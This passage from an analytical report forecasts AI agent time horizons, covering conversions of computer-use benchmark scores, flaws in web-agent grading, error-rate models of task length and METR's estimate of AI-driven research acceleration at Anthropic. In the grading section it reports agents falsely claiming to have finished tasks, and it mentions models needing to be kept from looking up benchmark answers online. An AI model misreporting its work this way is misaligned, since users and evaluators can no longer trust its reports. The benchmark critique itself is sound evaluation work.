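Log-odds correct for this. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

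$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% have log-odds of about 0, 1, 2 and 3. The steps are equal in log-odds, although the percentage rises by 23 points, then 15, then 7. The scale also has no upper limit. It suits time horizons because METR's curve is a straight line in log-odds. With a slope of 0.6, each unit corresponds to 1.67 doublings of the horizon, or a factor of about 3.2.

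The table below converts the OSWorld scores, assuming for simplicity that every task takes a person 155 seconds. That figure is the median of 112 seconds divided by the human success rate, following METR's method.

| Date of score | Model | Score | Log-odds | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | −1.74 | 21 seconds |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% | −0.94 | 52 seconds |
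| May 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | −0.30 | 1.8 minutes |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.10 | 9 minutes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 1.82 | 21 minutes |

That is almost six doublings in 22 months, or one every 3.7 months, which is close to the recent rate for software. The gap between the two hasn't closed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's software tasks, 69 times its horizon on OSWorld. A year later, the longest software horizon was about 12 hours, set by Claude Opus 4.6, and the OSWorld figure was nine minutes, a ratio of 78. Both ratios fall within METR's range of 40 to 100.

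These horizons are rough estimates. The first three scores come from the original OSWorld and the last two from the corrected version, and the models ran in different scaffolds. Part of GPT-5.4's lead over earlier models probably comes from sharper screenshots. The slope of 0.6 comes from software tasks. If the true slope on OSWorld were 1.0, the same scores would imply a doubling every six months. A 21-minute horizon is an extrapolation on a benchmark whose median task takes two minutes, and METR's shortcut is least reliable for extrapolations.

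By contrast, a forecaster relying only on WebArena would conclude that web agents' progress had slowed sharply. The same conversion gives a doubling every five and a half months between GPT-4's 14.9% in mid-2023 and Operator's 58.1% in January 2025, but only every 12 months from then to the 75.7% of May 2026. The conversion uses log-odds, which already allow for the smaller room for improvement at high scores, so the percentage scale can't explain the slowdown. It may reflect which developers were still running the benchmark. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables from autumn 2026 don't include WebArena, so the record lacks the year's strongest models.

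### What makes the live web harder to forecast

WebArena and most of OSWorld use fixed environments. Real websites change, so tasks based on them become outdated. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on real sites, and found that 47% were either impossible to carry out or had an outdated reference solution. Researchers deal with this by dropping or replacing tasks. *Web$hell* (2026), for example, left out questions from another benchmark if the page with the answer had disappeared or no longer contained it. Each repair is reasonable, but scores from 2025 and 2026 may then come from different tests.

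Search benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI warns that it ran BrowseComp on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on different dates, so the scores reflect changes in its search system and the internet as well as in the model. It also blocked a longer list of sites for GPT-5.4 to keep the model from finding the benchmark's answers online.

Many sites try to block automated visitors. The agent in *Surfer 2* (2025) scored 97.1% on WebVoyager, an older live-web benchmark, and did well on nearly every site except the Cambridge Dictionary, which blocked it with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Online-Mind2Web leaves out tasks on sites with strong protection of this kind, so its scores measure only how well agents do on sites that let them in. Sites could block agents more often even as the models improve, and these scores would not show it.

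Logins are another obstacle, partly because a tester can't easily give an agent hundreds of real bank and email accounts. MyPCBench instead simulates a user with a history and logged-in accounts on 17 web applications. Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score in July 2026, completing 62.0% of tasks perfectly, well below its score on OSWorld-Verified.

Lenient grading has also inflated reported scores. Before Online-Mind2Web, developers reported scores of around 90% on WebVoyager, which uses a language model to judge each run. Xue and colleagues found that this judge often accepted an agent's false claim to have finished. Browser Use, one of the agents with a score near 90%, scored 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web when people did the grading. The drop reflects both the lenient judge and WebVoyager's easier tasks. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's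 tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

Automatic graders can also be too strict. Xue and colleagues reproduce a WebArena comparison in which human reviewers passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7's runs and the benchmark's own rules passed 30.8%. Their replacement judge, WebJudge, identifies a task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it agrees with people about 86% of the time, but it also tends to score agents lower than people do. Steel.dev lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% by human grading and 57.3% by WebJudge. If a trend mixes human and WebJudge scores, a gap of 12 percentage points can hide several months of progress or create the appearance of it.

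Correcting automatic verdicts by hand helps, depending on how it is done. Three annotators for *cotomi Act* checked every verdict. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) rechecked only the failures, so its corrections could only raise the score. WebArena-Verified corrects the test itself, with audited tasks and reference answers, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on it, lower than the scores smaller teams had reported on the original test.

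Few of the highest scores come from independent tests. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two standard scaffolds, and the best, GPT-5, got 42.3%. Its maintainers have since paused adding new models. The scores above 97% come from a leaderboard that uses human grading, which Careerflow offers to developers for $3,500 per full set, according to its *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. The graders may well be fair, but the company sells to the firms it grades.

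Agents can sometimes score well on a computer-use benchmark without relying on the screen. An agent that can run code may be able to change a spreadsheet with a short script instead of using the menus. OpenAI advertises this as a strength of GPT-5.4, which can operate a browser by writing code as well as by clicking. The method makes no difference to the user, but it gives a forecaster a score that combines programming skill, which is improving fast, with the ability to work through an unfamiliar interface. The official OSWorld-Verified results now mark entries that act through code and list screen-only models separately.

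All this assumes that websites will stay indifferent or hostile to agents, and they may not. A shop that wants agents' business could simplify its checkout or let agents order through a direct connection, without reading a page. Some services already offer such connections. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on tasks that drew on 36 servers built to give models access to outside tools. Where that happens, web work becomes more like software work, and agents could catch up quickly. But a site that depends on advertising has good reason to keep agents out. Either way, success rates would depend on commercial decisions that can't be predicted from benchmarks of models.

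Some evidence suggests that agents can already handle ordinary websites in bulk. A customer quoted by OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 portals for property taxes and homeowners' associations. It succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and within three attempts every time, compared with 73% to 79% for earlier models. The task was narrow and the figures come from a launch announcement, but the portals were working websites rather than test sites.

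### The software trend with a lag

The evidence suggests that computer use in a stable environment follows the software trend about two years behind. In 2025, METR found similar growth rates and a gap of that size, and OSWorld scores since then fit that pattern. The 21-minute computer-use horizon implied for August 2026 lies between the software horizons of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the lag is between 18 and 27 months.

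This estimate rests mainly on one benchmark and a slope taken from another trend, and WebArena's slower progress counts against it. But it makes a testable prediction. If the lag holds, agents in late 2027 should handle computer tasks that take people several hours about as well as they handled software tasks of that length in late 2025. Their low rate of full completion on OSWorld 2.0 shows that they were still some way short of that in mid-2026.

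Ability on the live web can't yet be placed on a trend. Scores on Online-Mind2Web rose from 61% to 98% in about 16 months. That is a large gain, but the benchmark's difficulty levels are based on the number of steps, not the time a person would need. It also leaves out the best-defended sites, and the seven tasks still failed are too few to measure further progress. To establish a trend, researchers would need human times and success rates for individual tasks, including ones that take hours. In 2025, METR put task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena at the top of its list of future experiments.

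## The view that steady exponential growth will continue

The simplest forecast is that the frontier time horizon will keep multiplying by about the same factor every year. People who hold this view argue that they don't need to know which invention will bring the next doubling, because the trend has never depended on a single invention and the resources behind it also grow exponentially.

The trend has continued through several changes in training methods. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, and trained GPT-3 the same way on a far larger scale. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it added training on people's judgments of the model's answers. In late 2024, it added reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning for o1, and a few months later it trained o3 to use tools while reasoning. A forecaster in 2019 would have foreseen few of these changes, but could have predicted the whole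 series well by assuming a doubling about every 196 days. METR also describes the growth it measured over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend.

The growth of reinforcement learning is a good test because some people expected it to break the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Developers did scale up reinforcement learning enormously, and several completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. But GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the tasks METR was then using. By the post's estimate, the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, so growth was somewhat faster but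 there was no very large jump.

The history is less smooth than this argument suggests. The horizons of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the long-run trend averages a pause and a period of fast growth. The doubling times in the LessWrong post also get shorter each time, which doesn't fit a constant rate. Progress did pick up again after the pause, at least as fast as before, but seven years include only three or four big changes of method, which is a small sample.

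The argument from inputs doesn't rely on that sample. AI companies have spent exponentially growing amounts on computing power (compute). Each dollar also buys more compute every year, and better algorithms and data make each unit of compute more useful. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) multiplies these three trends to get the growth of effective compute. For example, if spending triples in a year, hardware efficiency rises by 40% and algorithms become 2.4 times as efficient, effective compute grows about tenfold. Spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue keeps up, as it has so far.

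AI abilities seem to increase with compute. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the Epoch Capabilities Index correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the index, exponential growth in spending on compute produces steady gains. This doesn't explain why steady gains should make the length of tasks that agents can complete grow exponentially.

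### From errors per step to task length

Fogelson and colleagues give a simple explanation, which they credit to Sinha and colleagues (2026). Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent fails each one with probability *e*, and a single failed step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for *n* gives the 50% horizon in steps:

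$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e* when *e* is small, so halving a small error rate roughly doubles the horizon. An agent that fails 1% of steps completes half of its 69-step tasks. At an error rate of 0.5%, it completes half of its 138-step tasks, and at 0.1%, half of its 693-step tasks.

The same improvement is much harder to see on short tasks. On a ten-step task, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, and halving it again raises success only to 97.5%. A benchmark made of ten-step tasks would seem to level off while the horizon kept doubling. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so new models would soon make little difference. The other wants to hand over the longest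 task an agent can finish with tolerable reliability, and would keep benefiting from each new model.

For the horizon to grow exponentially, the error rate has to keep shrinking by a constant factor each year. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, offer a reason to expect that. A language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power of compute. If the error per step does the same, *e* is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is effective compute and α is a constant. If *C* then multiplies by *g* every year, the doubling time in years is

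$$D = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha \ln g}$$

The doubling time stays the same as long as α and *g* do. A method that gets more out of extra compute raises α and shortens the doubling time, while slower growth in compute lengthens it. If compute grew only as a power of time, the horizon would too, and the straight line on METR's chart would flatten.

Some direct evidence supports the link with compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite Whitfill and colleagues (2025), who find a power-law relationship between training compute and time horizon, although some of their results were imputed from benchmark scores.

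### The rate that compute would predict

With published values, the formula predicts much slower growth than METR has measured. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute under Chinchilla, a standard scaling law for language models, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the example above, a 90-fold increase takes almost two years. The horizon would double about every 23 months, but in METR's data it has doubled every six or seven months since 2019, and about every four months recently.

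If compute grows tenfold a year, a seven-month doubling time requires that a fourfold increase in compute be enough to halve the error rate. For a 3.6-month doubling time, a twofold increase would have to be enough. Even if effective compute has grown much faster than tenfold a year, that can't plausibly close the whole gap. If halving the error rate takes 90 times as much compute, a seven-month doubling time would require compute to grow more than 2,000-fold a year.

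One likely reason for the gap is that Chinchilla describes mistakes in predicting ordinary text, most of which would not ruin a task. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing the task, so it can directly reduce the mistakes that make a task fail. Agents can also correct their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches half of those errors in time has the same horizon as one that errs on 0.5% and catches none. The failures that Kwa and colleagues examined suggest that correcting mistakes mattered, since o1 was far less prone than GPT-4 to repeat an action that didn't work.

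Better algorithms may also change α itself. Fogelson and colleagues cite research finding that much algorithmic progress makes performance improve faster with scale, rather than acting like a fixed boost in compute. Letting a model work longer on each task seems less promising. They also cite an analysis in which the philosopher Toby Ord found that the extra time brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon.

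Together, these effects could explain the difference, but nobody has a scaling law for them as well tested as the one for text prediction. So although the explanation shows why a steadily falling error rate would produce exponential growth, the growth rate still has to come from METR's measurements. A forecaster who knew only next year's compute budget could not use the explanation to work out next year's horizon.

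### The half-life model

The step-by-step explanation also predicts how success should fall as tasks get longer. If each step takes a person about the same time, a constant chance of failure per step becomes a constant failure rate per minute of human time. The agent's success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

*S(t)* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and found that it explained Kwa and colleagues' data well.

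The model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon one sixty-ninth as long. But Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. Agents therefore fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts, and if the two curves match at the 50% horizon, agents must fail at long tasks less often than it predicts.

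Other analysts therefore tried the Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ equals 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 analysis by Hamilton that found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and near 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord withdrew the claim that the rate is constant and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

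The table compares the curves for an agent with a ten-hour horizon.

| Human time of the task | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, κ = 0.7 | METR's curve, *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 87% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 71% | 65% | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve are almost identical up to the horizon and differ only for longer tasks, where there is little data to choose between them. The constant-rate curve predicts higher success on short tasks and far lower success on long ones.

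A falling failure rate would be encouraging for long projects, because an agent that got through the first day would be less likely to fail on the second. Zhao shows that the curve can't establish that the rate falls, because METR compares tasks of different lengths instead of following one task as it gets longer. These tasks also differ in how hard they are for an agent.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are easy, with a 5% chance. The agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks, 49.1% of three-hour tasks and 43.9% of four-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within each task, but treating all the tasks as equally hard makes it appear to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to 11% in the fourth. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks, so a growing share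 of its successes are on easy ones.

Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves a general version for METR's type of curve. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for many of the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao also simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant failure rate. A Weibull fit to the simulation gave a κ of 0.53, lower than any value Hamilton reported for the best models.

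Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when an agent attempted the same task repeatedly, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, that would happen in only about 60% of cases. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a great deal in difficulty, which must be true for the alternative explanation to hold.

How often repeated runs agree also gives a clue to how the failure rate changes during a task. At a constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult four-hour task, so the ordinary horizon should be four times as long as the horizon for four successes in a row. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao discusses, found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long on average. In Zhao's model, that means the failure rate rises as the task goes on,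 the opposite of what the Weibull fits seemed to show. An anonymous study of the same data, still under review, also found a rising rate after correcting for differences between tasks.

This conclusion also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's results can't be used to check this because they don't include any task at two lengths. Zhao tested it in four preregistered experiments, in which two open reasoning models worked on problems that a program could score step by step. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that the shorter and longer versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists that the models had to work with in the longer version. The problems were artificial and the models were not frontier agents, but the results suggest that an agent's error rate per step depends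 partly on the length of the task.

### What remains of the explanation

Exponential growth doesn't actually require a constant failure rate. Suppose the accumulated risk of failure rises as some power *k* of a task's length, so that the chance of success is exp(−*e t*ᵏ). The 50% horizon is then

$$h = \left(\frac{0.69}{e}\right)^{1/k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the original result. The repeated runs imply a value of about 1.6, at which a task twice as long carries about three times the risk. Halving *e* then lengthens the horizon by 54% instead of doubling it, and doubling the horizon requires cutting *e* to about a third. But if *e* falls by the same percentage every year, the horizon still grows exponentially. Differences in difficulty between tasks change the 0.69 but not the rest of the formula. The explanation therefore still holds without the half-life model, although the gap between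 the growth predicted from compute and the growth METR has measured becomes even larger.

Steady exponential growth requires the value of *k* and the mix of easy and hard tasks to stay about the same as horizons get longer, and *e* to keep falling at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian have evidence that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

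Some of the steep growth after May 2024 was probably easy for this reason. GPT-4o, with a horizon of five minutes, was near the start of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nine months later and with a horizon of an hour, was past the end of it. But growth didn't then slow, as it should have if the flat stretch explained all of the earlier growth. The horizon went from one hour to about 12 in the following year, doubling about every three and a half months. Those doublings are better evidence for a steady rate than the earlier ones, because they came on the part of the scale where each doubling seems to take a similar improvement in the model.

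### From 40 hours to a work year

Anyone who expects steady growth still has to choose a rate. METR's results from November 2026 give a starting point of roughly 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. After 12 months, the horizon would be

$$40 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 400 \text{ hours}$$

METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The projection for one year out is about 2,100 hours at the short end and 220 hours at the long end, so even a forecaster certain that growth will stay exponential would face an almost tenfold range.

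Kinniment and colleagues' own naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours, or five working weeks, in July 2027. This fivefold increase from the 40-hour starting point requires 2.3 doublings, which take a little over eight months at the central rate.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software with agents instead of buying it, gives a separate estimate of the rate. Malo, Yu and Qiu fitted a line to METR's earlier results for frontier models released since 2023, leaving out any horizon above 16 hours. The fitted doubling time was 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. They extended the line to horizons of a work month (167 hours) and a work year (2,000 hours), and described the result as an extrapolation, not a forecast that customers will stop buying software.

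The table applies these rates, and METR's long-run rate, to a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (short end of METR's interval) | 2,100 hours | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months (METR's central estimate) | 400 hours | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 129 days (Malo and colleagues) | 280 hours | August 2027 | November 2028 |
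| 4.9 months (long end of METR's interval) | 220 hours | September 2027 | March 2029 |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 145 hours | December 2027 | November 2029 |

The work-year dates are spread over two years, compared with nine months for the work-month dates, because a work year is between five and six doublings away and a work month is about two.

The starting point affects the dates less. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so counting from its release instead of from METR's report would make every date about two months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the older tasks in February 2026. Starting from there, the 129-day doubling time gives a horizon of a work month in June 2027 and a work year in September 2028, both within about two months of the dates in the table.

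All these dates are for 50% success, and the dates for 80% success are later. In the data that Malo and colleagues used, the model with the longest 50% horizon, 17.4 hours (outside the range that METR considers reliable), had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If that ratio stays the same, models reach an 80% horizon of one work month two and a half doublings after they reach a 50% horizon of the same length. At 3.6 months per doubling, that moves the date from July 2027 to about April 2028.

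The 80% dates are also less certain than the 50% dates. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss (2026) in which the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty or an average over easy and hard tasks. A factor of ten is more than three doublings, which take about a year at METR's central rate.

METR's extrapolation will be one of the first that can be checked. It puts the horizon at 200 hours in July 2027, while the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days would put it a little under 100. Either result would be compatible with exponential growth, but the lower one would suggest that the recent fast rate had not lasted. Distinguishing between the two will require a much narrower interval than the one METR gave for Claude Opus 4.6.

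## The view that progress will speed up

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before, which would make growth superexponential. They give two independent reasons. The first is that long projects tend to break into shorter ones, so beyond some length extra hours may add little difficulty. The second is that agents speed up the research that produces better agents.

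### Long projects as bundles of shorter ones

Cotra argued in March 2026 that longer tasks are generally easier to divide among people. A one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is hard to divide because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project divides fairly well, and teams nearly always divide up projects that take years. Few long tasks are like proving a hard mathematical conjecture, where one person may think for a year before making a breakthrough.

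In the extreme version of this argument, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that no single agent had to remember the whole project. Doing 80-hour tasks even four times out of five would take a 50% horizon of about 400 hours, because the 80% horizon on METR's curve is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. At METR's central rate, agents would reach that in about November 2027.

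Cotra thinks the extreme version probably fails, because dividing up a project is itself a long task. It might take two months to split a six-month project precisely enough for people with no view of the whole to carry it out. If planning always takes a third of a project's length, an agent can handle projects three times as long as its horizon. That is a one-time gain of 1.6 doublings and doesn't speed up later growth. If planning time rises only as the square root of project length, each doubling of the horizon quadruples the longest project an agent can handle, which is faster growth but still exponential. Length stops being an obstacle only if planning time levels off as projects get longer.

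The pieces also need checking. A six-month project is about 1,000 hours of work, or 25 pieces of 40 hours. An agent that succeeds at each piece half the time would get all 25 right about once in 33 million tries. If something reliably catches each failure, the agent can retry the failed piece and will need about 50 attempts in all.

Cotra argues that agents could handle the planning problem because they are much cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than any human team. This might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. METR's data don't show the effect yet. In Nguyen and Fithian's refit, difficulty for AI keeps rising in a nearly straight line for tasks longer than 30 minutes, although the suite has few tasks long enough to test the idea.

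### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The feedback argument starts from the fact that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use their own agents to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

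The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

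METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past progress on the index forms a straight line, so an acceleration appears as a steeper slope. METR dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. It found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This wider range is a judgment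 based partly on evidence that Anthropic didn't allow METR to publish.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution is less certain still. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

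Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The cuts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup, so readers cannot check the 80% figure, although they can examine the 1.9 figure in some detail.

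Anthropic's public statements are not a good guide to how much AI speeds up its research. In its August risk report, the company estimated that AI sped up its research less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below twofold, and it considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

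### A steeper line or a single jump

A larger model could explain part of the change. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, belonged to a larger class than the company's Opus models. By Anthropic's figures, the earlier trend rose 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put it about five months ahead. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the earlier trend. This looks more like the effect of a single increase in model size than a faster rate of progress.

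In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone could support this reading, but argues that unreleased models rule it out. Scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview, and including the newer internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The data also allow for both a jump and a faster rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope after it. The later line is 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if it starts ten weeks later to allow for a delay before the model affected research. On this reading, the jump explains well under half of the acceleration. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The feedback argument predicts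 a rate that keeps increasing, but the chart has few models and wide error bars, so several short lines could fit it by chance.

The choice of company makes a bigger difference. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make any later speedup look larger.

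Time horizons provide a rough check on the size of the acceleration. Horizons have grown exponentially while the capabilities index has risen steadily, so doubling the index's slope should halve the doubling time of horizons. Before the acceleration, METR estimated that doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. Halving these estimates gives 45 to 66 days, almost entirely below METR's November interval of 64 to 149 days. An acceleration of 1.4 times gives 64 to 94 days, which is within the interval. The comparison is inexact because METR changed its task suite between these estimates, but it favors the smaller acceleration for the frontier as a whole.

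### From double the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the rate of progress, because researchers' work is only one of several inputs.

Let *s* be the yearly growth in effective compute that comes from better software and *c* the growth that comes from training compute, both measured in logarithms. If total growth doubles and *c* stays the same, software's contribution must rise from *s* to 2(*s* + *c*) − *c*. The required speedup in software progress is

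$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

Software progress has to become three times as fast if software and training compute contributed equally before, or 2.5 times as fast if training compute contributed half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

Software progress in turn depends on labor and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making progress two to three times faster with the same experiment compute then takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor required keeps rising. Cotra estimates that it reaches about ten times the original amount after several months at the higher rate.

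A tenfold speedup is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. That is more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, since a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much useful work per hour. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but it comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

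Other estimates are much lower. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), participants put the increase in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR had tentative reasons to think even that was too high. The same participants reported a median speedup of three times, so the estimate depends heavily on whether people are asked about value or speed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Redwood Research judged a fourfold speedup at Anthropic very unlikely.

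An experiment can avoid the problems of self-report. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a small pilot on one well-defined task. It compared two models, so it doesn't measure the total speedup over working without AI, but gains of that size with each new model would add up quickly.

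Cotra inferred the tenfold figure, without measuring researchers, from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. If the true speedup is only two or three times, either AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks or the square-root assumption is wrong.

Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds. Researchers who could do a year's work in a month would build better models, which would let them do the same amount of work in even less time. Extrapolating this trend gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive because it assumes each round of improvement will keep speeding up the next.

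### Where the loop could weaken

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that, with experiment compute held fixed, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labor. Ten times the labor would then make progress only about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor would make it ten times as fast. If labor can't replace compute at all, extra labor soon adds nothing.

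Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this point against METR's 80% estimate. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but companies also use compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

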